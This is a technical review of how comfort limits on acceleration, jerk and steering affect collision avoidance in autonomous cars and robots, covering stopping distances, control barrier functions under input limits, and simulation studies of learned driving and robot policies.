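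Part of the gap comes from differences in the participants and the test circumstances. The managers were used to test drives, whereas the Delft participants could not see what was coming, and some said the unpredictability itself was uncomfortable. In another study that Hoberock reviewed, transport specialists rated nearly every motion as milder than other passengers did. The questionnaire's wording matters too, since a scale that mentions discomfort may lead people to report it.

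Data processing can also change a threshold. De Winkel and colleagues describe research on Swedish trains that estimated the jerk at which 20% of passengers reported discomfort. The threshold was 0.42 m/s³ with one filter applied to the measurements and 1.18 m/s³ with the other.

Posture also makes a large difference. *Passenger Stability Within Moving Railway Vehicles* (Powell and Palacín, 2015) reports that standing passengers who faced forward without support lost their balance at 0.13 g (1.3 m/s²) on average, while passengers in forward- or backward-facing seats began to slide off only at 2.45 m/s². A braking limit can therefore make a tram safer for its passengers, and operators told Powell and Palacín that emergency track brakes carry a high risk of injuring them. This reason for a limit is much weaker in a car whose occupants wear seat belts.

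Yet some research on cars uses limits for standing passengers. According to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the tightest comfort profile they used derives from measurements of standing passengers on public transport. The jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³ in the table of stopping distances has a similar origin. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* took it from a study of a driverless bus by Bae, Moon and Seo (2019), *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus*, which used even lower limits in its own planner, 0.9 m/s² for acceleration and 0.6 m/s³ for jerk.

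The choice of threshold greatly affects the stopping distance. If the car in the last row of that table used Hoberock's upper figure for jerk, 2.9 m/s³, it would stop from 20 m/s in 77 metres instead of 99.

Comfort thresholds can also trigger emergency braking without limiting its force. Kovaceva and colleagues describe systems that intervene only once the driver can no longer avoid a collision comfortably. With the comfort limits in the table, such a system could intervene at 99 metres, well before the 22 metres at which the hardest braking is only just enough.

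### When the car can no longer stop

Beyond the edge of the kernel, every state counts as lost, whether the car would hit the obstacle at walking pace or at full speed. For the people involved, the difference is enormous. If the car has reached full braking before the impact, and the obstacle is *D* metres away when the car first detects it, the impact speed is

√(2*a*(*d* − *D*)).

This is the speed from which the car could have stopped in the metres it was short of. If it hits the obstacle while still building up its braking, one has to work out its speed at that point from the jerk limit. For an obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead of a car at 72 km/h, the results are:

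| Limits | Impact speed | Kinetic energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s², no jerk limit | No impact | 0% |
| 7 m/s², 20 m/s³ | 19 km/h | 7% |
| 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ | 47 km/h | 42% |
| 7 m/s², 5 m/s³, 1 s wait | 70 km/h | 94% |
| 3 m/s², 0.9 m/s³ | 68 km/h | 90% |

The car with the comfort limits needs 37 metres more to stop than the car that waits, but it hits the obstacle at a slightly lower speed because it starts braking at once. A designer who compares only stopping distances would miss this.

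Each metre of full braking removes the same amount of kinetic energy, whether or not the car stops. At 7 m/s², a metre removes 3.5% of the energy the car had at 72 km/h. At the same braking rate, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 9 metres and removes 64% of the energy the car had at 50. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this reduction in speed may be the difference between a pedestrian's death and a mild injury. Energy is only a rough guide to harm, since injuries also depend on the victim's age and on which part of the car hits them.

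A rule that allows hard braking only when it can still prevent the collision would therefore be a mistake. The car with limits of 7 m/s² and 20 m/s³ needs 32 metres to stop, so it can stop in time if the obstacle appears at 33 metres. If the obstacle appears at 31 metres, the rule forbids hard braking, and a car that takes no other action hits it at 72 km/h, whereas braking hard would have reduced the impact speed to 14 km/h.

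### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that the tyres can deliver the deceleration *a*. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², even a car that brakes fully at once needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, whatever its software permits. Brakes also take time to respond. A lag of 0.2 seconds adds 4 metres at this speed, on top of any deliberate wait.

Steering may prevent a collision when a car can no longer stop in time. Moving 2 metres sideways at a constant 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 18 metres. That is shorter than any stopping distance in the table, but the calculation ignores the time needed to turn the wheels and assumes a free lane. Kovaceva and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if either braking or steering would prevent it.

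The formula also ignores the traffic behind, where a braking limit can prevent a collision. Suppose a driver follows at 20 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of 26 metres if the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² without a jerk limit, but only 7 metres if it brakes under limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³.

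## Control barrier functions when actions are limited

The stopping-distance formula describes one manoeuvre by one car. A machine that chooses a new action hundreds of times a second needs a test it can apply to any action in any state. Engineers often build this test from a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is non-negative on a chosen safe set. But if they choose the function without accounting for the limits on the machine's actions, there may be states, which tend to lie close to the obstacle, where no permitted action passes the test.

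### The barrier condition

The safe set of a control barrier function *h* contains every state *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For a car in traffic, *h* could be the actual gap to the vehicle ahead minus the required gap.

By Nagumo's theorem, the car stays in the safe set if *h* does not fall when it is zero. A controller that checked only this would do nothing until the last instant. Some earlier methods required *h* never to fall at all, which would forbid a car from ever using up spare distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, describe the compromise that is now standard. In every state, some permitted action *u* must satisfy

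ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the agent is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, for example, a car with 20 metres to spare may lose them at up to 10 metres per second, and a car with 2 metres to spare at up to 1 metre per second.

If a controller varies smoothly enough with the state and always meets this condition, the agent never leaves the safe set. Conversely, Ames and colleagues show that if some controller can keep the agent in a closed and bounded set, then *h* meets the condition for some choice of α. Outside the set, α is negative, so *h* must rise. The controller therefore steers the agent back if a gust of wind pushes it out, provided that the agent's actions are strong enough.

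### Changing an action as little as possible

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it when it would lead out of the safe set. With a CBF, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If *u*₀ is the proposed action and *U* is the set of permitted actions, the problem is to

minimise |*u* − *u*₀|² subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)) and *u* in *U*.

This is a *quadratic program*, because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The barrier condition is linear in *u* for any system whose motion depends linearly on the action, as a car's acceleration depends on the force at its wheels. When *u*₀ passes the test, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it picks the nearest action that passes. For a car that can only brake or accelerate, this means braking only as hard as the condition requires.

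If *U* is unlimited, a solution exists whenever the action has any effect on *h*, because a strong enough action always satisfies the constraint. If *U* is limited, the strongest permitted action may be too weak, and then the program has no solution.

### Running out of solutions

Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give a one-variable example. A quantity *x* changes at the rate *x* + *u*, where the action *u* can be anything from −1 to 1, and *x* must not exceed 2. The natural barrier function is *h* = 2 − *x*. It would work for every *x* up to 2 if *u* were unlimited, but with these limits *x* still grows at a rate of 1 when it reaches 2, even if *u* is −1.

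The last recoverable state is *x* = 1, because beyond it even *u* = −1 cannot stop *x* from growing. Suppose a controller keeps proposing *u* = 1 and the filter uses α(*h*) = *h*, so the barrier condition becomes *u* ≤ 2 − 2*x*. The filter first intervenes at *x* = 0.5. At *x* = 1 it still allows *u* = 0, so *x* grows past this point. At *x* = 1.5 the condition requires *u* = −1, the strongest available correction, and beyond that the program has no solution. If the controller then holds *u* at −1, *x* passes 2 about 0.7 units of time later.

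Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 1.5, the program has a solution at every step, although failure is already inevitable. An engineer who uses the first unsolvable program as an alarm will therefore get it too late. A steeper α delays the alarm further. With α(*h*) = 4*h*, the program has solutions up to *x* = 1.8.

### Cruise control with a cap on braking

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) works through the same problem for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind slower traffic. The safety rule is that the gap in metres must be at least half the speed in km/h. For a gap *D* and a speed *v* in m/s, this gives *h* = *D* − 1.8*v*.

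The program treats the set speed as a soft constraint and the gap as a hard one, so when the two conflict, the car departs from the set speed to keep the gap. In simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 metres behind a vehicle doing 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s. It keeps the required gap throughout, but its acceleration and braking exceed typical comfort limits because the program does not limit the force at the wheels.

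Simple arithmetic explains the harsh braking. If the lead vehicle's speed is steady and drag is negligible, the barrier condition requires a deceleration of at least

(*v* − *v*ₗ − α(*h*))/1.8,

where *v*ₗ is the lead vehicle's speed. A car that reaches the edge of the safe set at 22 m/s, behind a vehicle at 10 m/s, must brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s².

Ames and colleagues then capped the wheel force at a quarter of the car's weight, which limits braking to 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²). They explain that the forces allowed for comfort are typically far below the limits set by the engine, brakes and road. With this cap, the original *h* is no longer a valid barrier function, because when *h* = 0 the car can keep the required gap only if it is closing on the car ahead at 4.4 m/s or less.

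To repair this, they calculated how much gap the car needs if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can and the car responds at once with its own maximum. At each moment of this manoeuvre, they add the distance lost so far to the gap that the car's current speed requires. The largest total is the gap the car must have at the start. If both vehicles have the same braking limit *a*, and *v* is at least *v*ₗ + 1.8*a*, the result is

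1.8*v* + (*v* − 1.8*a*)²/(2*a*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*a*).

At lower speeds, the original 1.8*v* is enough. Ames and colleagues call the barrier function based on this gap "optimal" because it gives the largest safe set possible under the cap when drag is ignored. In the terms used here, that set is the restricted kernel.

They also built a simpler "conservative" version. It counts the gap required at the car's initial speed throughout the manoeuvre, even though the requirement shrinks as the car slows. The formula becomes 1.8*v* + (*v*² − *v*ₗ²)/(2*a*) for a faster car behind a slower vehicle. For a car at 22 m/s behind a vehicle at 10 m/s, the two formulas give these required gaps:

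| Braking limit of both vehicles | "Optimal" | "Conservative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g | 40 m | 64 m |
| 0.25 g | 82 m | 118 m |

The cap more than doubles the gap that even the best barrier function requires. At 0.25 g, the simpler formula adds another 36 metres, which result from simplifying the mathematics rather than from any limit on comfort or brakes.

In the simulations with the cap, both versions kept the required gap and stayed within the force limits. The car braked earlier than before and took longer to reach its set speed. It followed more closely with the "optimal" function than with the "conservative" one. As on the track, early braking makes up for the limit only if the car detects the slower vehicle in time. A car 60 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is outside both capped safe sets, even though its real brakes could still keep the required gap.

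Ames and colleagues applied the same method to steering. Their car may drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of its lane, and its sideways acceleration is capped at 0.3 g, again partly for comfort. A car drifting outward at speed *s* needs *s*²/(2*a*) metres to stop drifting, where *a* is the maximum sideways acceleration. At 1.5 m/s, that distance is 0.38 metres with the 0.3 g cap but would be 1.15 metres with a 0.1 g cap, so a car drifting this fast from the centre of the lane would exceed the 0.9-metre limit.

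### Two kinds of conservatism

The "conservative" barrier function makes the safe set smaller. A designer can instead leave the set unchanged and choose a cautious α, which restricts what the agent may do inside it. Engineers call both approaches "conservative".

Take the original *h* = *D* − 1.8*v* again, with α(*h*) = γ*h*. A car at 22 m/s approaches a vehicle that holds a steady 10 m/s, and its driver would like to keep going at 22. The filter slows the car only as much as the condition requires. Solving the equations of motion without drag gives:

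| γ (per second) | Gap at which braking starts | Hardest braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 64 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 1 | 52 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 46 m | 4.1 m/s² |

The safe set is the same in every row. With a cap of 2.45 m/s², the first two settings work and the other two leave the program without a solution partway through the approach. At least in this scenario, a cautious α can therefore make the car brake early enough to make up for a barrier function that ignores the cap.

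It can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the slower vehicle moves into the lane 60 metres ahead. Braking at 2.45 m/s² is enough to keep the required gap from anywhere beyond 51 metres if the other vehicle's speed stays constant. But with γ = 0.1, the condition immediately requires 5.5 m/s², so the program has no solution even though the state is recoverable. With γ = 0.5, the condition requires 1 m/s² at first and never more than 2.4.

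The car's next action depends on its fallback policy. If it brakes at the cap whenever the program fails, the false alarm does no harm here. If it shuts down or waits for a human to take over, a needlessly strict α could cause the failure the filter was meant to prevent.

Instead of keeping γ fixed, the program can be allowed to raise it, with a penalty for doing so. Agrawal and Panagou did this in a simulated docking with a space station, where a 1,000 kg spacecraft with limited thrust had to stay within a 10-degree cone. Raising γ does not weaken the condition at the edge of the safe set, because α(0) is zero for any γ.

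### Removing the lost states in advance

A more systematic repair is to remove unrecoverable states from the safe set before the agent runs. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) propose an additional constraint in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* that keeps the agent away from states where the barrier condition and the action limits conflict. They point out that this constraint must itself be compatible with the limits, or it will create the same kind of conflict.

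Agrawal and Panagou build such constraints in rounds. They start with *b*₀ = *h* and define

*b*₁(*x*) = the minimum over all *u* in *U* of [ḣ(*x*, *u*) + α₀(*h*(*x*))].

Taking the minimum, which corresponds to the most dangerous permitted action, ensures that no permitted action can make *h* fall wherever *h* = 0 and *b*₁ ≥ 0. An agent that keeps *b*₁ non-negative therefore cannot cross the original edge, so the filter needs to check only *b*₁.

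In their one-variable example, the most dangerous action is *u* = 1. With α₀(*h*) = *kh*, the function works out as

*b*₁ = (2*k* − 1) − (*k* + 1)*x*,

which is non-negative up to *x* = (2*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 1, the new edge is at 0.5. With *k* = 2, it is at exactly 1, the true edge of the kernel. With *k* = 5, it is at 1.5, where *u* = −1 is still too weak to stop the growth, so one round is not enough.

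The remedy is to repeat the step with *b*₁ in place of *h*. For *k* = 5 and α₁(*b*₁) = 2*b*₁, the second round moves the edge to 0.67, and the permitted actions can keep the system from crossing it. With α₁(*b*₁) = 4*b*₁, the edge moves to exactly 1. The rounds stop when every remaining state has a permitted action that satisfies the ordinary barrier condition for the latest function, which is then an *input-constrained control barrier function*.

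The resulting set is safe, but it may be smaller than the kernel. With *k* = 1, the method discards every state between 0.5 and 1, although all of them are recoverable. The designer has to find good choices of α by trial and, for realistic systems, cannot compare them with the kernel's true edge because it is not known.

Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on the cruise control problem with a cap of 0.25 g and two rounds. They compared it with a controller that ignored the cap when planning and then clipped its output to fit. The clipped controller began to brake at 5.0 seconds, hit the cap at 5.9 seconds and then failed to keep the required gap. The new controller began to brake at 2.9 seconds and kept the gap. They did not compare it with the barrier functions that Ames and colleagues had designed for the cap, so the test shows that accounting for the cap helps, but not which way of doing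 so is better.

To check their final function, they used a numerical solver to search for the state where the condition was hardest to meet. The condition held by a comfortable margin at the state it found. But the search problem is non-convex, so it can have several low points, and an ordinary solver may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

### Learned barriers

When nobody can derive a barrier function by hand, a computer can fit one to sampled states. *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (Liang and Lo, 2022) does this for a two-variable model of a jet engine. The safe set is a polygon, and each side is defined by a linear function whose coefficients the computer adjusts. At each of 200 sampled states, some permitted action must satisfy the barrier condition for all sides at once.

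Liang and Lo ran the method with unlimited actions and with actions limited to between −9 and 9. The polygon was significantly smaller with the limit. They suggest that the missing states lie too close to the unsafe region for the engine to escape within its limits. This is plausible, but they have not proved that their method finds the largest possible safe set, so part of the difference could come from the fitting. The polygon also has no guarantee between the sampled states.

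Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, trained a neural network for a harder system, a four-rotor drone balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four limited inputs. Training alternated between searching the edge of the safe set for states where even the best permitted action was too weak to keep the system inside it, and changing the network to reduce the problem at those states.

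They compared the result with a simpler function whose form they had picked by hand and whose parameters they had optimised for the same goal:

| | Learned | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge states where a permitted action suffices | 99% | 79% |
| Simulated flights that stayed in the safe set | 99.0–99.6% | 79–80% |
| Volume of the safe set (learned = 1) | 1 | 54 |

The hand-designed set was far larger because it included many states from which the drone could not recover. For example, it placed no limit on how fast an upright pendulum could be swinging, although a fast swing soon topples it. A designer who chose the function with the larger safe set would have picked the wrong one.

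To keep the program solvable in the remaining 1% of edge states, Liu and colleagues allow small violations of the barrier condition. The drone then always gets a command, but in those states the command has no safety guarantee. They accept this so that their method can handle ten variables, while the most general exact methods typically handle only six or seven.

### Comfort by design or by accident

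In *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, Beaver (2024) asks which barrier function leaves an agent the most freedom under a given action limit. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from a vehicle moving at constant speed, that function allows any closing speed up to √(2*as*), the highest from which the car can still brake in time. Here *s* is the gap beyond the minimum distance and *a* is the hardest permitted braking.

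Many designers use a straight line instead and allow closing speeds up to *ks*. On that line, the car must brake at *k* times its closing speed. If it can brake at 7 m/s² and may close at up to 20 m/s, *k* can be at most 0.35 per second. The permitted closing speeds are then:

| Gap beyond the minimum | Square root | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 8.4 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 11.8 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
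| 20 m | 16.7 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 40 m | 23.7 m/s | 14.0 m/s |

A car closing at 20 m/s has to start braking with 57 metres to spare under the linear barrier, and with 29 metres under the square-root barrier. In Beaver's simulation, the linear barrier also makes the car brake before it needs to.

Passengers may prefer the earlier braking. Beaver accepts this but argues that designers should impose comfort explicitly rather than get it by accident from a poor barrier function. The calculation supports his argument, because a car that holds its speed until it reaches the straight line must immediately brake at the full 7 m/s², and the braking becomes gentler only as the car slows. This jolts the passengers early and prevents the car from using some states from which it could have stopped safely.

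A second reason to keep the two apart is that an engineer can see an explicit comfort term in the program, measure its effect and relax it in an emergency. If comfort is instead a side effect of α, nobody may realise that the filter treats recoverable states as unrecoverable.

But a designer can impose comfort limits explicitly in two ways. Ames and colleagues imposed their comfort cap as a hard limit on every action, which raised the required gap from 40 to 82 metres in the example above. If the designer instead applies comfort limits only to the proposed action *u*₀ and lets the filter use the full strength of the brakes, the car drives gently in ordinary traffic and the safe set does not shrink. This has the same effect as the rule that lifts a limit at the edge of the kernel.

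The argument for a cautious barrier is that the square root leaves no room for error. A car that is closing at 20 m/s and brakes a tenth of a second late is still closing at about 5 m/s when it reaches the minimum gap. Some margin is therefore necessary, but its size should depend on how late or how wrong the system can be, and a straight line does not account for this.

### A margin for disturbances uses up braking

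Designers often add such a margin to the barrier condition itself, to cover wind, slopes or errors in the model. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, examine what happens to this margin when actions are limited. The condition becomes

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)) + *d*²/ε,

where *d* measures how strongly the action affects *h*, and ε is a positive number that the designer sets and may vary with *h*. (With several actions, *d* is a vector and *d*² is its squared length.) A smaller ε means a larger margin. In earlier work, designers chose ε by trial and error, and the resulting filter could ask for more than the machine was able to deliver.

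Li and colleagues derive the exact smallest ε for which some permitted action satisfies the condition in a given state. If no permitted action satisfies the condition in that state even without a margin, no such ε exists.

Unlike the earlier work on barriers, this result quantifies how action limits weaken the safety guarantee. A larger ε keeps the program solvable, but a disturbance may then push *h* further below zero. With α(*h*) = γ*h* and a disturbance of at most δ, *h* can fall at most εδ²/(4γ) below zero.

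For the cruise control rule, *d* has a size of 1.8, and the margin requires 1.8/ε m/s² of extra braking. Suppose the condition without a margin already requires 2 m/s² of braking, γ is 0.5 and the disturbance is at most 1.2 m/s². With a cap of 6 m/s², ε can be as low as 0.45, and the gap can fall at most 0.3 metres short of the requirement. With a cap of 2.45 m/s², ε must be at least 4, and the bound on the shortfall rises to 2.9 metres. The comfort cap weakens the protection against disturbances even when the car can still meet the basic condition.

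In the paper's own simulation, a lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s to a stop, and the following car can brake at up to 6 m/s². A filter with a hand-set margin from earlier work exceeded the car's limits. The new method stayed within them and kept the smallest gap of the four controllers tested, without a collision.

The method's general guarantee requires every safe state to lie within a set distance of a sample point. The simulation used 2,000 points and a distance of 0.1, for gaps up to 60 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s for each vehicle. In those units, meeting this requirement would take millions of points, so the simulation illustrates the method, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

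### What the guarantees assume

All the cruise control guarantees depend on what the lead vehicle can do. Agrawal and Panagou assume that it holds a known, constant speed. Beaver makes the same assumption, but notes that the guarantee fails if the lead vehicle slows down. Where safety is critical, he suggests assuming that the lead vehicle makes an emergency stop. Ames and colleagues allow for the lead vehicle braking, up to a limit that the designer sets.

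That limit matters most when the car's own braking is capped. If both vehicles travel at 22 m/s and neither can brake harder than 0.25 g, the formula for the "optimal" function requires a gap of 40 metres. If the vehicle in front can brake at 0.8 g, as an ordinary car can on a dry road, the capped car needs 72 metres. A designer who applies the comfort cap to both vehicles will certify a gap that is far too short.

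The proofs also assume that the controller acts continuously, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next step. Xiao and colleagues warn that an action acceptable at the start of a step can carry the agent into a state where the next program has no solution. To avoid this in their drone tests, Liu and colleagues predicted one step ahead and applied the safe action whenever the drone would otherwise cross the edge before the next check.

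## Simulation experiments with learned policies

The proofs so far describe what a limited agent could do if it always chose well. To find out how limits affect an agent that has to learn, researchers train the same program with and without them and count its failures. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained driving policies by reinforcement learning on 80,000 traffic scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, and tested them on 10,000 others. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds, and the policy chooses an action for every car ten times a second. The reward has simple terms for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Some policies had no comfort limits, while others had to stay within either an "aggressive" envelope, based on the extremes of observed human driving, or a tighter "normal" one,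 based on what seated passengers accept. Both envelopes cap acceleration and jerk, forwards and sideways. The researchers trained each version three times from different random starting points.

### How the permitted actions change at every step

In this simulator, a policy chooses from a fixed set of 91 actions, each combining one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering rates (how fast the front wheels turn to a new angle). To keep a car inside the envelope, the simulator must compute which actions are allowed at every step.

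This is simple for braking. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, for example, acceleration can change by at most 0.5 m/s² in a tenth of a second, so a coasting car can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² in the next step. Steering is harder because sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s² may point its front wheels up to 19 degrees from straight ahead at 5 m/s, 5 degrees at 10 m/s and about 1 degree at 20 m/s.

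Braking also changes the car's next speed, and therefore how much it may steer. At every step, Rothenhäusler and colleagues try 17 steering rates and, for each, calculate which accelerations would keep the car within the envelope. They then keep the largest rectangle of steering rates and accelerations in which every combination is allowed, making sure it contains the previous action where possible. The rectangle leaves out some combinations that the envelope would permit, and because it is chosen without regard to obstacles, these could include the one a car needs in an emergency.

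The easiest way to apply the rectangle is to keep the fixed menu and move, or *clip*, every forbidden action to the nearest edge. Suppose the menu's 13 steering rates run from −60 to 60 degrees per second in steps of 10, and only rates from −5 to 5 are allowed. Six choices become −5, six become 5 and one stays at 0. The policy loses nearly all its fine control, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call "grid collapse". *Action masking*, which deletes forbidden actions from the menu before the policy chooses, would leave only the 0 here.

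Their adaptive method instead spreads all 13 choices over the allowed range at every step. The middle choice repeats the previous action whenever that is still allowed.

### More collisions under tighter limits

The table shows the results without limits and for the adaptive method under each envelope. The last column is the remainder, which should consist of cars still driving when the scene ended.

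| Limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive envelope | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% | 0.75% |
| Normal envelope | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% | 3.85% |

There were 48 collisions per 10,000 cars without limits, 165 under the aggressive envelope (3.4 times as many) and 227 under the normal one (4.7 times as many). These differences are far larger than the variation between training runs, where the standard deviation of the collision rate was at most 0.03 percentage points. Rothenhäusler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that enforcing the envelope has little downside, since the aggressive version lowers goal completion by less than two percentage points. Goal completion barely reflects the increase in collisions because most cars never need an emergency action.

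The drop in goal completion under the normal envelope is less serious than it looks. More than half of the additional cars that missed their goal neither collided nor left the road, so they were probably just too slow.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute the unlimited policies' low collision rates to last-second manoeuvres. These policies left the aggressive envelope in well over a quarter of all steps. Their jerk peaked at 46 times the limit, while their acceleration stayed below twice the limit. Real brakes and steering cannot respond that suddenly, so the 0.48% collision rate is probably too low for a real car without comfort rules.

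Their claim that the envelope "rarely binds" is less convincing. In about 74% of its steps, the adaptive policy under the aggressive envelope accelerated or braked harder than the normal envelope allows. The aggressive envelope ruled out the most extreme actions but did not make the driving gentle. A car that already brakes hard in ordinary traffic has less braking left for an emergency.

Part of the increase in collisions may come from how hard the policies were to train. In another version, the policy chose jerk instead of acceleration. With its acceleration capped but its jerk allowed to exceed the aggressive limits, 1.16% of its cars collided. When the researchers also held its jerk to those limits, the rate rose to 1.79%. They explain that jerk affects a car's position only indirectly, which makes it harder for a policy to learn which choices were good. The 1.16% therefore reflects this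 difficulty as well as the cap on acceleration.

Finer control did not always reduce collisions either. The adaptive method had slightly fewer collisions than clipping under the aggressive envelope (1.65% against 1.68%). It had more under the normal envelope (2.27% against 2.12%), although more of its cars reached their goal there.

### What the driving test cannot separate

The experiment did not test a car limited only by its tyres, brakes and steering motor. The collision rate of such a car is probably between 0.48% and 1.65%, and the aggressive comfort limits would be responsible only for the difference between its rate and 1.65%. They would account for little of the increase from 0.48% to 1.65% if the car's rate were 1.5%, but for most of it if the rate were 0.6%.

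All cars in a scene also run the same policy. When one car makes a mistake, the car next to it may be able to swerve out of the way, but the envelope weakens the emergency actions of both. In real traffic, a comfort-limited car would mostly meet human drivers, who can brake as hard as their cars allow but also make mistakes that these policies do not. The increase in collisions could therefore be smaller or larger on a real road than in simulation.

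The researchers trained a new policy under each limit. These policies had 2 billion steps to learn to brake earlier or keep longer gaps, so the results show the effect of a limit after the agent has adapted to it. Adding the same limit to a trained policy, as a company might after passenger complaints, would probably cause more collisions. But all the policies trained for the same number of steps, and if driving under a limit takes longer to learn, more training might have reduced the effect of the limits.

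Researchers could settle some of this by replaying every collision under the envelope from two or three seconds before impact. They could then apply the test from the first section, checking whether any action within the envelope could have avoided the collision, or whether only physically realistic actions outside it could have.

### Rewarding agents for keeping their options open

An agent with limited actions can compensate by avoiding states where only one action is safe. Massiani and colleagues found that a common training technique encourages this. The technique rewards the agent for choosing actions at random, to a degree the designer sets.

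The technique measures randomness by *entropy*. If an agent chooses each action with probability *p*, the entropy of its choice is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all actions. It is largest when all actions are equally likely, and for *n* actions it then equals ln *n*. The agent maximises

expected reward + α × expected entropy,

where both terms add up over all future steps, with later steps counting less. The number α is called the *temperature*.

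An agent that must never leave the viability kernel can choose at random only among safe actions. If a state has *k* safe actions, the agent's entropy there is at most ln *k*. On the track from the first section, the car with *b* = 2 can choose any of its three actions at speed 4 with 10 free cells, so its entropy can reach ln 3, or 1.10. In the same state, the car with *b* = 1 has to brake, so its entropy is zero. An agent that is rewarded for entropy therefore avoids states with only one safe action and, to a lesser degree, the states that lead to them.

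Rewarding an agent for the number of safe actions in each state would not work as well as rewarding it for entropy. Massiani and colleagues give an example of a state with many safe actions, most of which lead to a state with hardly any. An agent rewarded for the count can visit the first state and then take the one good exit. To earn the entropy reward, it would have to use the other actions too, and would end up where it has few options.

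The first experiment used a small grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff. At low temperatures, the agent took a short route close to the edge. At higher temperatures, it kept further away and took longer to arrive. When the objective was entropy alone, an agent starting on the left tended to head for the far corner instead of the goal.

The second test used a simulated pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips by 90 degrees. The agent earned more the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to recover from that angle. Training involved no outside disturbance. Afterwards, the researchers took the most probable action in each state and added random noise to it at every step. The motor command can range from −2 to 2, so noise of up to 1 is half the maximum. Each figure is the average success rate over 25 trained policies, with 100 attempts each:

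| Temperature | Noise up to 1.0 | Noise up to 1.6 | Noise up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% |

The agents trained at higher temperatures leaned less, which lowered their reward but left them more room to correct an error.

Results were similar but less consistent for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. With noise of up to half the maximum command, it avoided failure in 31% of attempts at a temperature of 0.1, in 92% at 0.8 and in 83% at 1.0. But its hops became slower, and at high temperatures some policies learned to stand still, which is very safe for this robot but fails at its task of moving.

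Massiani and colleagues have not proved that higher entropy makes an agent robust to noise. The noise in their experiments consists of many small, independent errors, whereas a pedestrian stepping into the road is a single large change. Keeping away from the edge of the kernel should help in both cases, but they tested only the first. They also did not vary which actions the agents were allowed to take, so their results do not show how much of the loss from a comfort limit this technique could recover.

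### Smoothness penalties in robots

Learned policies tend to send motors rapidly changing commands that real machines cannot follow. Robot designers usually address this by penalizing abrupt actions during training, and they rarely forbid such actions outright.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, measured what such penalties cost a simulated 80 kg humanoid robot that copies recorded human movements. An attempt fails if the robot strays too far from the recording, for example if a tracked body part is more than half a metre out of place. On a set of hard movements, the results were:

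| Training | Success rate | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 91.8% | 0.54 |
| No penalties | 95.3% | 1.46 |
| Smoothing outside the reward | 93.4% | 0.56 |

Abruptness is the average squared change in the command from one step to the next. Removing the penalties prevented 43% of the failures. The penalised robot had still failed some movements when it practised only those it had failed before, so a lack of practice does not explain the whole difference. But the researchers also removed penalties for effort, such as high motor torque, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

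The robot without penalties acted abruptly even outside difficult moments. In 4,309 of 4,319 recordings, rapid jitter made up a larger share of its commands than it did with the penalties. Jiang and colleagues consider the policy unfit for a real robot, so it is an unrealistic baseline, like the cars without limits.

The third row suggests that the form of the penalty matters. An ordinary smoothness penalty applies to every change in the command, so it penalizes the sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 equally, because each contains three changes of size 1. The method in the third row penalizes only changes in the rate of change, so it penalizes the zigzag heavily and the steady rise not at all. With this method, the robot kept almost half of the improvement in success with hardly any extra abruptness.

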